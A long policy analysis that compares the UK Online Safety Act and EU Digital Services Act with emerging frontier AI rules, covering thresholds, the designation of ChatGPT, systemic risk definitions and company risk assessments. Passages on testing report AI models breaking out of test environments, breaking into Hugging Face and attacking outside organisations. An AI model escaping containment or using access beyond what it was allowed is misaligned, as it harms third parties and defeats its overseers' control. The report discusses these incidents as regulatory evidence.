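# Lessons from the Online Safety Act and the Digital Services Act for regulating frontier AI

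## The two platform laws and the frontier AI rules

The Online Safety Act (OSA) is a 2023 UK law that requires companies to protect users of their online services from illegal content, and children from content that is legal but harmful to them. The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a 2022 EU law that regulates online intermediaries, from internet access providers to social networks and marketplaces, with the heaviest duties on the largest platforms and search engines. The two laws were the first large attempts to make technology companies assess and reduce the dangers of their own services under a regulator's supervision. Since 2025, lawmakers in Europe and the United States have applied much the same method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The platform laws started a few years earlier, so they have a track record that the AI rules mostly lack.

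### The Online Safety Act

The OSA applies to three kinds of service with links to the UK: user-to-user services, where one person can come across what another has posted; search services; and pornography sites. A user-to-user or search provider must first write a risk assessment covering how users could encounter illegal content on the service, how likely that is and how severe the harm would be. A user-to-user provider must then run proportionate systems that prevent the gravest material, such as child abuse images, from reaching users and quickly take down other illegal content once the company knows about it. If children are likely to use the service, the provider must also keep pornography, and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, away from children of every age. For content such as bullying and violence, it only has to protect the age groups at risk.

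A company breaks the Act when these systems are inadequate. Giacomo Bertelli and Victoria Grimoldi explain in MediaLaws' *Platform responsibility under the DSA and the OSA* that a particular illegal post matters in an OSA case mainly as evidence of what the systems missed. The dispute is over whether the risk assessment was "suitable and sufficient" and whether the measures matched the risks.

Parliament left the detail to Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, which writes the codes of practice and enforces the Act. The codes list concrete measures, and a company that adopts them is treated as having met the corresponding duty. Slaughter and May's *The EU Digital Services Act and UK Online Safety Act* (2025) counts 41 measures for user-to-user services and 33 for search in the first codes. These include naming a person accountable for online safety and collecting safety metrics when testing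 changes to an algorithm. Linklaters' *The Online Safety Act 2023* puts Ofcom's guidance at more than 3,000 pages.

The timeline below takes its dates for assent and the start of the duties from Bristows' *OSA vs DSA* and Ofcom's *Important dates for Online Safety compliance*.

- April 2019: the government publishes its Online Harms White Paper, the proposal from which the Act grew.
- March 2022: ministers bring the Bill to Parliament.
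- 26 October 2023: the Bill receives Royal Assent and becomes law.
- 16 December 2024: Ofcom publishes the first codes, and companies get three months to assess their illegal-content risks.
- 17 March 2025: the duties on illegal content begin. The children's safety duties follow on 25 July.
- October 2025: Ofcom issues its first fine, £20,000, to the message board 4chan for failing to answer a request for information.

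### The Digital Services Act

The DSA sets out its duties in tiers. Every intermediary must explain its content rules and report on its moderation. Hosting services must also let anyone notify them of illegal content and give reasons to users whose posts they restrict. Online platforms, a subset of hosts, must also provide a complaints system for users and a high level of privacy and safety for minors. The top tier covers very large services, which the European Commission designates by their number of EU users.

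The DSA requires very large services to assess each year the systemic risks that arise from their design and use. It does not define "systemic risk" but lists four groups: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic debate, elections and public security; and harm to public health and minors, including gender-based violence. Companies must reduce the risks they find, share data with researchers and, as *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) describes, undergo an outside audit every year. The DSA does not oblige them to monitor users' content in general, which contrasts with the OSA's preventive duties.

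Under the Digital Services Act, national authorities called Digital Services Coordinators enforce the common duties, and the Commission supervises the very large services. Most big providers have their EU base in Ireland, so, as MediaLaws points out, much of the national work falls to the Irish regulator.

- 15 December 2020: the Commission proposes the DSA.
- October 2022: the European Parliament and the Council complete its adoption.
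- August 2023: duties begin for the first very large services.
- 17 February 2024: most of the remaining provisions begin to apply.
- 12 July 2024: the Commission publishes its first preliminary findings, a provisional statement that the social network X has broken the law.
- December 2025: the Commission issues its first non-compliance decision and fines X €120 million.

The EU took five years to get from proposing the Digital Services Act to issuing the first penalty under it, and the UK took about six and a half for the Online Safety Act. Anyone hoping to copy these laws for frontier AI should probably consider those timelines first, because the leading models change every few months.

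### The rules for frontier AI

The law most similar to the DSA is the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI. Its rules for frontier AI cover general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a category centred on the most capable models. Their developers must notify the Commission, evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

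"Systemic risk" has a different meaning in the AI Act. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) breaks the Act's definition into parts. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale to the products built on those models. A code of practice from July 2025 narrows the focus further, to four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capability; and harmful manipulation.

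These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces them, gained its powers only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to models, order companies to reduce risks, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines. The Commission says it will start with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and keep its formal powers in reserve.

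American rules come from the states and from one voluntary agreement. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes a similar duty to publish and a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. At the federal level, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams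 and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

As of early December 2026, the UK has no frontier AI law and no government bill for one. Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Two years later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that the country still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical specialists, tests leading models before release, but it is not a regulator and depends on the companies' cooperation. In October the AI minister confirmed in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026) that the institute was testing the latest models. He raised possible changes to a cyber security bill already before Parliament but did not announce a frontier AI bill. *UK wants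 to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

### Four differences between platforms and frontier AI

Whether a tool for regulating platforms would also work for AI developers depends a good deal on how many firms the regulator oversees. Ofcom has estimated that the OSA may reach more than 100,000 providers, and SCL's *Ofcom sets out online safety priorities and roadmap* (2026) reports that Ofcom admits it must therefore choose where to concentrate. Standard measures and thousands of pages of guidance make sense for that many firms, but Slaughter and May noted reports of specialist forums, one with 50,000 members, closing because they lacked the resources to comply. There are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, which is closer to the DSA's top tier of some two dozen very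 large services. A regulator can talk to each developer separately, but it has few similar firms to compare, so a poor risk assessment may be harder to spot.

Platform harm is also frequent enough to measure. According to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a running log of the Act, Ofcom's first statutory report on content harmful to children, published in October 2026, found that most children said they had seen harmful content within a four-week period. It also found that exposure had not changed significantly in the nine months after the children's duties began. This result reflects badly on the Act, but a regulator can use it. No survey can show whether the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack fell last year, and Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, records continuing disagreement over what the risks are and how likely they are. Near misses could provide some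 of the missing evidence, and Narayan has said that ministers are considering how organisations might identify and report them. Some everyday AI harms are common enough to measure, such as the sexualised deepfakes and biased profiling of prisoners that the Joint Committee on Human Rights gives as examples in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026).

A social network can't harm anyone until it has users, so platform law can concentrate on services in operation, though the OSA does require a fresh risk assessment when a company significantly changes its service. An AI model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently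 assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans think the breaches could still count as a failure of risk assessment. If they are wrong, the EU's main frontier rules do not cover testing, when the best-documented incidents so far took place. The British committee listed controls on internal deployment, training and containment among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements.

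The last difference concerns lawful speech, the source of much of the political trouble around platform law. The OSA explicitly regulates some legal content to protect children. The DSA has no specific duty on legal but harmful content, but Bristows expects its systemic-risk duties to cover some of it. American politicians have attacked the DSA on free-speech grounds. In 2024 J.D. Vance, soon to be vice president, appeared to suggest that the United States should reconsider its support for NATO if the EU acted against X. Frontier AI rules are less open to this criticism because the risks from weapons, hacking and loss of control depend mainly on what a model can do. Manipulation is the exception among the code's four specified risks. Adding false information or discrimination to that list would revive the dispute over speech.

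### Poor template or best evidence

Some critics think AI law should avoid this model. Dom Hallas, head of the Startup Coalition, a British lobby group, made that case in *AI rules cannot mimic the chaos*, shortly before the OSA became law. He argued that a bill about "online safety" had invited every interest group to add its own concern, from ticket touting to edited photographs, while ministers promised to remove harms that nobody had defined. He thought a general AI bill would go the same way, because AI is not a single technology. This is a fair warning about general bills, but it applies less to a law that names a few risks and binds a few developers, and it predates all of the OSA's enforcement.

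*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) raises a more recent objection, which concerns the mechanism of regulation. The research, which Microsoft helped to fund, examined UK platform regulation and three other regimes. All four assume that a company can foresee the risks of its activity, control them and explain what went wrong. An AI agent receives a goal and chooses its own means, so its user may be unable to do any of this. Knowledge of the risks is also split among the developer, the firms that adapt the model and the user. Supervision after the event therefore comes too late to manage the risk. The paper's proposed remedy includes bringing developers within the rules, which the frontier laws already do. The lack of foresight is harder to fix, because developers can also fail to predict what their agents will do, as the breaches of 2026 suggest.

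The opposite view is that platform law, whatever its faults, is the best evidence anyone has. Platform law and the frontier AI rules use largely the same tools, and in the EU they have the same enforcer. The AI Office's powers are four months old and have led to no fines, while platform regulators have years of risk assessments, audits and contested cases to draw on. Disappointing results are also evidence, perhaps the most useful kind. Hacker and colleagues go further and argue that the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the newer AI Act, because it does not limit the concept to the most advanced systems or require an effect on the market. But their argument is about definitions and leaves open whether DSA risk assessments have made anyone safer.

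Under a recital of the AI Act, a company that builds an AI model into a very large service is presumed to meet the Act's corresponding duties if it complies with the DSA's risk duties, unless significant risks not covered by the DSA emerge. Hacker and colleagues point to Grok, the chatbot on X, which produced sexualised images of real people at scale without their consent. They argue that the presumption can hold only if platforms treat an embedded model as potentially changing all of their existing risks.

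## Who and what is covered

The platform laws choose their main targets by counting users. The frontier AI laws count computation and, in the United States, revenue.

Under the DSA, each platform and search engine publishes its average number of monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates a service as very large once it reaches 45 million users, roughly a tenth of the EU's population, and the heaviest duties apply four months later. Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that the number of designated services reached 28 in August 2026.

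The OSA applies to any user-to-user or search service with links to the UK. A service has such links if it has a significant number of UK users, targets the UK market, or poses a material risk of significant harm to people in the UK. The Act places additional duties on the most widely used services, which Ofcom lists in a register.

The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its developer has used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. The underlying test is whether the model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after a scientific panel alerts it, as Hacker and colleagues explain. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and applies its fullest duties only to developers with more than $500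 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act also combines compute with revenue, and The Paypers reports the same $500 million figure.

| Law | Test for the heaviest duties | How a company comes under them |
|---|---|---|
| DSA | 45 million average monthly EU users | The Commission designates the service, using the company's own figures |
| OSA (Category 1) | More than 34 million UK users and a recommender system, or more than 7 million with a recommender system and a sharing function | Ofcom assesses the service and adds it to the register |
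| AI Act | Capabilities on a level with the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 operations | The developer notifies the Commission, or the Commission designates the model |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Training compute and annual revenue above $500 million | The developer meets the test in the statute |

Compute has a clear advantage over a user count because a developer knows how much it has used before releasing the model. A regulator that waited for 45 million users would act far too late on a dangerous model. But compute only approximates capability, and Hacker and colleagues point out that advances in reinforcement learning and efficiency were already undermining the 10^25 threshold before the rules took effect. Under the revenue test, a well-funded laboratory could train a frontier model, sell almost nothing and stay out of the top tier. Low sales don't make a model safer, although sparing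 small firms is reasonable in most regulation.

### The OSA register

Services in Category 1 of the register have the most demanding extra duties. Ministers replaced an earlier plan to protect adults from legal but harmful content with duties for the services that most influence public debate. These services must let adults verify their identity and filter out unverified users. They must also protect journalism and political speech, apply their own terms consistently and guard against fraudulent advertising.

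Parliament told ministers to set the thresholds by user numbers and features, on Ofcom's advice. Ofcom looked for features that make posts spread "easily, quickly and widely". It chose recommender systems, which push content to new audiences, and functions for forwarding posts. It expected 12 to 16 services to qualify.

The High Court judgment in *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (Johnson, 2025) shows that ministers were uneasy about the result. In March 2024 the Secretary of State objected that the thresholds would probably catch Amazon but not Pornhub. Officials had not expected Wikipedia to qualify either. They considered excluding charities, services without advertising, and recommender systems that were not integral to a service, but feared that any of these changes would create loopholes. More research might have helped, but Ofcom believed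 it had no statutory power to do it until the first regulations were in force. Ministers therefore had to set the thresholds before the regulator could collect the information needed to set them well. The AI Act is more flexible here, because the Commission can amend the compute threshold as the technology changes.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, challenged the regulations in May 2025. About 26 million people in the UK use the encyclopedia each month. Many people write each article, so a reader who filtered out unverified editors would see articles that made no sense. The first sentence of the entry on Elizabeth II alone had 11 contributors. The foundation's other options were to disable important features or cut its UK readership by about three quarters. It had good evidence that the site was low-risk. In 2024 it received 664 takedown requests across all its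 projects and had to comply with four, while TikTok removed 63,723 items after reports of illegal content.

Johnson dismissed the claim on 11 August 2025. He held that the regulations were not irrational merely because they might catch some harmless services, and that the human rights arguments were premature because nobody had yet decided that Wikipedia was in Category 1. But he warned that the ruling was no "green light" for a regime that would significantly impede Wikipedia. He also suggested that the regulations could be read in ways that exclude the site. For example, a recommender system that only administrators use might not count.

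Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation* attributes the register's delay to this case. Companies had expected the register in summer 2025, but Ofcom published it on 10 July 2026. Ofcom's *Register of categorised services* lists 11 services in Category 1, including TikTok, YouTube and WhatsApp. Category 2A, for search engines with more than 7 million UK users, has four entries. Category 2B, for services with private messaging and more than 3 million UK users, has 24, including Pornhub and Mumsnet.

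Wikipedia is only on a watch list of "emerging" Category 1 services, which have no additional duties. Its readership is far above 7 million, so Ofcom must have concluded that it lacks either a recommender system or a sharing function in the legal sense. In *Wikipedia escapes Category 1 designation under the UK Online Safety Act* (Bradley-Schmieg, 2026), Wikimedia's counsel calls this "a novel reading of the law" and still regards a future listing as an existential threat.

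Publication brought only a few of the duties into force, such as those on free expression and privacy. Most of the important ones will not apply until codes are in place, which Ofcom has promised by mid-2027, more than three and a half years after the Act became law. Further delay is possible because, according to Ofcom's *FAQs* (2026), a company's appeal against its listing suspends the relevant duties until the tribunal decides. The same document confirms that the register is based on size and features, not risk, so a small, dangerous forum stays off it, although the Act's basic duties still apply there.

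In the judgment, Johnson accepted that rigid thresholds usually belong in systems such as social benefits, where officials make huge numbers of decisions and cannot tailor each one. Category 1 was likely to contain fewer than 20 services, so Parliament could have let the regulator choose them individually. It did not, and three years of argument over Wikipedia followed. There are also few frontier AI developers, so the case for individual designation is at least as good. The Commission's power to designate models below the compute threshold gives the EU some of that flexibility, though developers will be able to contest each designation.

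### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot in the DSA's top tier. OpenAI had declared an average of 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function over the six months to March 2026, more than three times the threshold. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) notes that ChatGPT had already passed 120 million EU users in late 2025. The Commission's difficulty was deciding what kind of service ChatGPT was, which took much of the following year.

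The DSA, which predates ChatGPT, defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT can do that, but it can also answer from its training without searching. The Commission called it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to users' queries, including by searching the web. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) had argued that ChatGPT is part search engine and part platform, because it also offers custom applications and continuing conversations. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that calling it a platform would have given OpenAI protection from liability.

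It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan reads it as covering the information retrieval function but not the conversational one. Technology law specialists Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) find in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the decision does not appear to separate the two functions. They also note that search users are only a small part of ChatGPT's EU audience.

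Article 34 of the DSA requires a company to assess risks from the design or functioning of its service "and its related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think ChatGPT's chat function may qualify as a related system, which would extend the assessment beyond search. Their reading seems right where chat and search overlap. The same model can write an answer with or without a web search, and a sensible assessment of the search results has to include the model that summarises them. A harder case is a teenager who confides in ChatGPT for months without triggering a search. OpenAI must assess the danger to that user if chat is a related system, but otherwise the assessment may not cover such intimate use at all.

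The Commission's designation of Snapchat is a precedent for the narrower answer, since it covered the social network but not the messaging. But Snapchat's messages between friends are fairly separate from its public feed, whereas chat and search in ChatGPT share an interface and much of their underlying technology. Even if the argument about related systems fails, Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the assessment to cover training data and how the model selects, ranks and cites its sources.

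Classification also depends on the service a chatbot is part of. A Commission source told Agence Europe (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*) that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is. A rival chatbot with the same abilities but 40 million EU search users would have none of the top-tier duties.

OpenAI must comply with ChatGPT's new DSA duties within four months of notification, "i.e. by January 2027", according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. In early December 2026, OpenAI is still preparing. The general DSA rules for search engines already applied to ChatGPT. News reports give different start dates for the new duties: the end of November in Hajdari and Stanciuc's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*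 (2026), and the end of December in PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

The DSA designation might also reduce the work OpenAI must do to comply with the AI Act. Under the AI Act's presumption for models built into very large services, OpenAI could try to count its DSA compliance towards its AI Act duties for the model behind ChatGPT's search. This is unlikely to succeed for biological weapons or loss of control, which the DSA was not written to address, but both laws cover manipulation and harm to elections.

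### Chatbots under the OSA

Ofcom has been more explicit than the Commission about how much of ChatGPT is covered. Its register lists ChatGPT Search in Category 2A, along with Feed Deep Dive, an AI search assistant on Facebook. A footnote limits the extra duties to the search engine and the search content it presents. Ofcom has made no finding that these duties extend to the rest of the chatbot.

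Other chatbots come under the OSA because they are part of a service it covers or because of what users do with them. Chandak (2026), in *Can we have a platform regulation without AI regulation?*, gives the example of Character.AI, which is a user-to-user service because people create chatbot characters there that others can talk to. Grok is covered as part of X. A chatbot that lets users share pornography with one another also falls within the Act.

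AI-generated content that a user posts has the same status as anything else they post. Smith, in *Does the UK Online Safety Act regulate AI?*, points to a clause that includes material a user generates with software or an automated tool. The Act can even treat a bot as a user, if it interacts with other users' content and the provider of the service does not control it. That last condition helps explain the gap in the law when a company's own chatbot writes something harmful to one person in private. No user has posted the material, and no other user can come across it.

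Chandak concluded in June 2026 that a standalone chatbot outside the regulated types of service had no duties under the Online Safety Act, however harmful its private answers. She proposes extending the Act to such services and requiring them to assess their risks, with voluntary assessments as a weaker alternative. Ofcom has mostly worked within the existing definitions. It said in a November 2024 open letter that an AI tool that searches multiple websites may be a search service, and the listing of ChatGPT Search applied that view. Slaughter and May found that by summer 2026 attention had shifted to proposals for a social media ban and for limits on the features open to 16- and 17-year-olds. Those proposals could add to Ofcom's work before the original Act is fully implemented.

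Extending the Online Safety Act to every chatbot would close a gap in child protection but do little about frontier risk. The Act's duties concern content that people encounter, and an AI agent could break into a company's servers without showing anyone harmful content.

### Two definitions of systemic risk

The two EU laws also differ in which risks a covered company must look for. The DSA lists four broad groups of risk. The AI Act covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and its code of practice names four such risks.

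Much depends on the word "specific", which Hacker and colleagues show can have several meanings. It could mean that only the best models pose the risk. Hardly anything would then qualify, because older models can also assist with hacking or disinformation. It could mean that the risk is markedly greater in the best models, as when a frontier model gives a would-be bioterrorist much more help than its predecessors. Or it could cover any harm from abilities that the best models happen to have, including ordinary text generation. Hacker and colleagues prefer the last, broad reading, but they conclude that the Commission's guidelines and the code support the second. On that reading, a risk that is severe but roughly equal in old and new models is not systemic.

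Chatbots' false statements, usually called hallucinations, have tended to become rarer as models improve, so it is difficult to call them specific to the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues see limited room to argue that a better model's errors are more convincing and therefore more harmful. The problem largely disappears under the DSA, where a false claim about voting procedures is a risk to elections and a false claim about a person is a risk to that person's rights, provided the model is part of a very large service. The same wrong answer in ChatGPT's search could therefore be part of a systemic risk under the DSA but not under the AI Act.

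Hacker and colleagues also think the AI Act's requirement of an effect on the EU market makes little sense for discrimination or damage to democracy, whose economic effects may be diffuse. They would read "market" broadly for now and eventually delete the requirement. They object that the code leaves fundamental rights off its list of named risks. Developers must still consider risks to these rights when they look for risks beyond the list, but Hacker and colleagues doubt many will give them much attention.

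Their case for the DSA's approach is conceptually persuasive. They cite "nudification" tools, which have caused serious harm at scale despite being built on image models far from the frontier. A definition based on model quality would miss these tools. They also argue that the frontier keeps moving, so a model could lose its systemic status when a better one appears, even if its use has not changed. That worry is weaker in practice because the 10^25 threshold is fixed, so an old model above it stays above it when a rival improves. Its developer would, however, have an argument for release from the duties.

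The DSA covers less than the comparison suggests, because it also has a threshold. A platform with 40 million EU users has no duty to assess systemic risk. But the DSA's threshold only limits who must act, while the AI Act builds the limit into its definition of systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues accept this. They propose that the AI Act define systemic risk broadly and then set separate thresholds for which models carry duties, based on compute, capability, release date or company size. They also accept the usual reasons for keeping those thresholds narrow, which are to spare small firms, give everyone a clear rule and concentrate enforcement on the most likely sources of harm.

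This separation would be an improvement, but it does not settle how many risks a frontier developer should have to assess. The paper's survey of earlier scholarship records several drawbacks to the breadth of the DSA's list. Critics say that because the list is open, political pressure and bargaining with the platforms can influence how it is interpreted. Computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists can also model the same risk in incompatible ways, and there is no principled way to choose between their models. A company facing a large fine can fairly expect to know what it was supposed to examine.

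Another argument for a short list of risks, which Hacker and colleagues treat too lightly, is that few people can competently judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. If the same team must also report on energy use, biased hiring and false citations, it may give less attention to rare catastrophic risks. The code's drafters faced this choice, and some of the resistance to a longer list came from the difficulty of calculating its cost to developers. The shorter list looks like the better starting point for the handful of companies at the frontier, but only if other laws cover what it omits. At present they do so unevenly. The DSA helps when a model is part of a very large service, and the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses leave out many ordinary chatbots.

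### Does the AI Act cover testing before release?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. After AI agents broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Some lawyers think the exemption puts such testing outside the office's authority.

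The text of the exemption appears to favour laboratories. It names testing, and its purpose is to let them experiment without treating every trial as a product. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that gets onto the internet by accident does not fit that definition well.

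Other parts of the Act support the opposite reading. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would add little if everything before release were exempt. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can happen while the model is still in training. It would be strange to require notice at that stage and then disregard how the developer contains the model. And the exemption would not cover tests on a model that was already on sale.

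The Commission appears to take the wider view. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models. Constantin reports that the requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Asking about containment does not prove that the AI Office has authority over it, and a developer that lost a case on this point would have good reason to appeal.

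California's SB 53 largely avoids the problem because its duties begin with training. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts to train a sufficiently large model, and the biggest developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. If the narrow reading of the AI Act prevails, a San Francisco laboratory could have to report to California on a model it has never released, while the EU would have to wait until the model went on sale.

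## Risk assessments written by the companies

Both platform laws require each company to write down how its service could hurt people, rate the risks and choose measures to reduce them. The regulator examines the result afterwards. Lawmakers chose this order because companies know their own services best. TikTok's engineers, for example, know how its feed works, while officials in Brussels or London start out knowing very little about it. But a company can save work and money by rating its own risks as low.

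### Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA

A very large service must finish its first risk assessment by the date the top-tier duties begin to apply to it, and must repeat the assessment at least once a year. It must also assess the risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them.

Under Article 34, the company must consider how its own systems contribute to risk. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) lists the five contributing factors: recommender and other algorithmic systems, content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising systems, and data practices. The company must also consider deliberate abuse of the service, for example through fake accounts, and differences between regions and languages.

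The Digital Services Act gives companies little instruction on evidence. A recital calls for "the best available information and scientific insights" and for consultation with the groups affected. Article 34 requires companies to consider the severity and probability of risks but sets no scale for rating them. TikTok, X and Meta combine severity and probability into an "inherent" risk, which is the risk before any safeguards. TikTok and X then account for their safeguards to get a "residual" risk, which they put in a band such as "medium".

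Article 35 requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures tailored to the risks it found. It could redesign a feature, adjust its recommender system or change how it sells advertising. The company sends its report to the Commission and its national coordinator, and keeps the supporting documents for three years in case either asks for them. It publishes a version without confidential material within three months of receiving that year's audit, so the public had to wait until November 2024 to read the first assessments, which companies completed in 2023.

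### Ofcom's four steps

Under the OSA, a company must assess the risks from illegal content and, if children are likely to use the service, write a second assessment of content harmful to them. It must review both at least once a year. It must also update them before any significant change to the service's design or operation, and whenever Ofcom significantly changes its view of the risks.

Ofcom's *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* turns the duty on illegal content into a four-step method:

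1. The company identifies the kinds of illegal content it has to assess and consults Ofcom's risk profiles, which link features of a service to particular harms. A service with private messaging, for instance, will find grooming on its list.
2. It rates each kind of harm as high, medium, low or negligible, according to how likely the harm is and how badly it would affect people. Every service should use basic evidence such as user complaints and past incidents. Large services, and those unsure of a rating, should add product tests or expert advice.
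3. It chooses safety measures, puts them in place and records what it did.
4. It reports the results to its senior managers, monitors the measures and keeps the assessment up to date.

The risk profiles give the Online Safety Act an advantage over the DSA. Ofcom built them from four years of evidence on online harms, so a small company does not have to discover for itself that livestreaming attracts certain offenders. Many of the measures in Ofcom's codes apply only to services with a medium or high risk of a given harm, so a company that rates its own risk as low has fewer obligations.

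In the UK, the company keeps the record of its risk assessment and gives it to Ofcom on request. In April 2026, Ofcom expected that categorised services would have to publish summaries later that year. Until then, outsiders could study the quality of assessments only in the EU and had to rely on Ofcom's account of those in the UK.

### What the published DSA reports contain

Nineteen services published reports in the first public round. The Knight Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, found that the companies did not meaningfully assess how the design of their platforms contributed to risk, and did not report the data, metrics and methods behind their conclusions.

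The reports are also hard to compare. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) finds that each of the eight platforms it covers used its own approach, except Facebook and Instagram, which both belong to Meta. It attributes this to a lack of official guidance on method. CERRE's *Elements for effective systemic risk assessment under the DSA* points to a more basic problem by comparing the DSA with financial regulation. Bank supervisors can define and calculate what a systemic failure would be, but nobody in the EU has agreed what failure would look like for civic debate or mental health, so companies have no agreed standard to measure their risks against.

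The most detailed reading of the reports is *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026) by ECNL, a civil society group. It covers three rounds of reports, from 2023 to 2025, for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. ECNL focused on fundamental rights and judged the reports against recommendations it had helped to write. Each report was more than 100 pages long, but none explained what level of risk the company considered acceptable or which benchmarks it had used to rate severity and likelihood. TikTok, for example, gave a single rating of "medium" for its residual risk to all fundamental rights, without indicating which rights were most at risk.

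Neither YouTube nor TikTok tried to explain in its risk assessment why it reversed so many moderation decisions on appeal. According to ECNL's figures, in the first half of 2025 YouTube reversed 247,357 of the 483,750 decisions that users had challenged, about 51%. TikTok restored roughly 43% of the disputed items, although it put the accuracy of its automated moderation above 98%. Both TikTok figures could be right, since users mostly appeal when they think the platform has made a mistake. X overturned 1% of the appeals against one of its warning labels and inferred that the label was about 99% accurate. That calculation treats X's own rulings on appeal as correct, and it covers a single type of label.

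*From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by two other civil society groups, Liberties and EPD, looks at elections and public debate. It compares the reports published in November 2025 with those of a year earlier for Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, TikTok, X and LinkedIn. Its reviewers scored each company from "very weak" to "very strong" on four benchmarks, including whether an outsider could judge if the safeguards worked. On that benchmark, Meta scored "very weak", and Google and LinkedIn "weak". The companies mostly blamed "bad actors" such as foreign propagandists and treated their own ranking systems as neutral tools that others might misuse. They listed many safeguards but gave no baseline figures, measurable outcomes or reasons for preferring one measure to another.

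*How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (Isola, 2026) examined three years of reports and found that Facebook and Instagram had no separate analysis of features that encourage compulsive use. Meta said that mental and physical well-being is relevant to every risk, so it did not need its own category. Isola suggests a commercial reason for such reluctance. Infinite scroll and personalised feeds hold people's attention, which platforms sell to advertisers, so an honest assessment may recommend measures that cost the company money.

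These studies have limits. ECNL, Liberties and EPD are advocacy groups that set their own demanding standards, and all the researchers worked from the public versions of the reports. DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports* (2024) raised the possibility of "hidden" redactions, meaning unmarked differences between the published and confidential reports. A metric missing from a public report might therefore be in the Commission's copy.

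The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national coordinators, could have used its annual overview of systemic risks to set a common standard, but in the first one it expressly declined to give guidance or judge compliance. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) describes that overview as largely a "descriptive compilation" in which readers cannot tell which source supports which claim. Liberties and EPD accept that a rigid template could have hidden problems that varied reports brought to light, though this reason for holding back gets weaker with each round.

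### Ofcom's review of the first UK assessments

Ofcom had the complete documents and found many of the same faults. In 2025 it collected 104 assessment records, totalling more than 10,000 pages. Resolver's *What Ofcom's Year 1 Reviews Reveal About Year 2 OSA Risk Assessments* breaks these down into 72 on illegal content and 32 on children.

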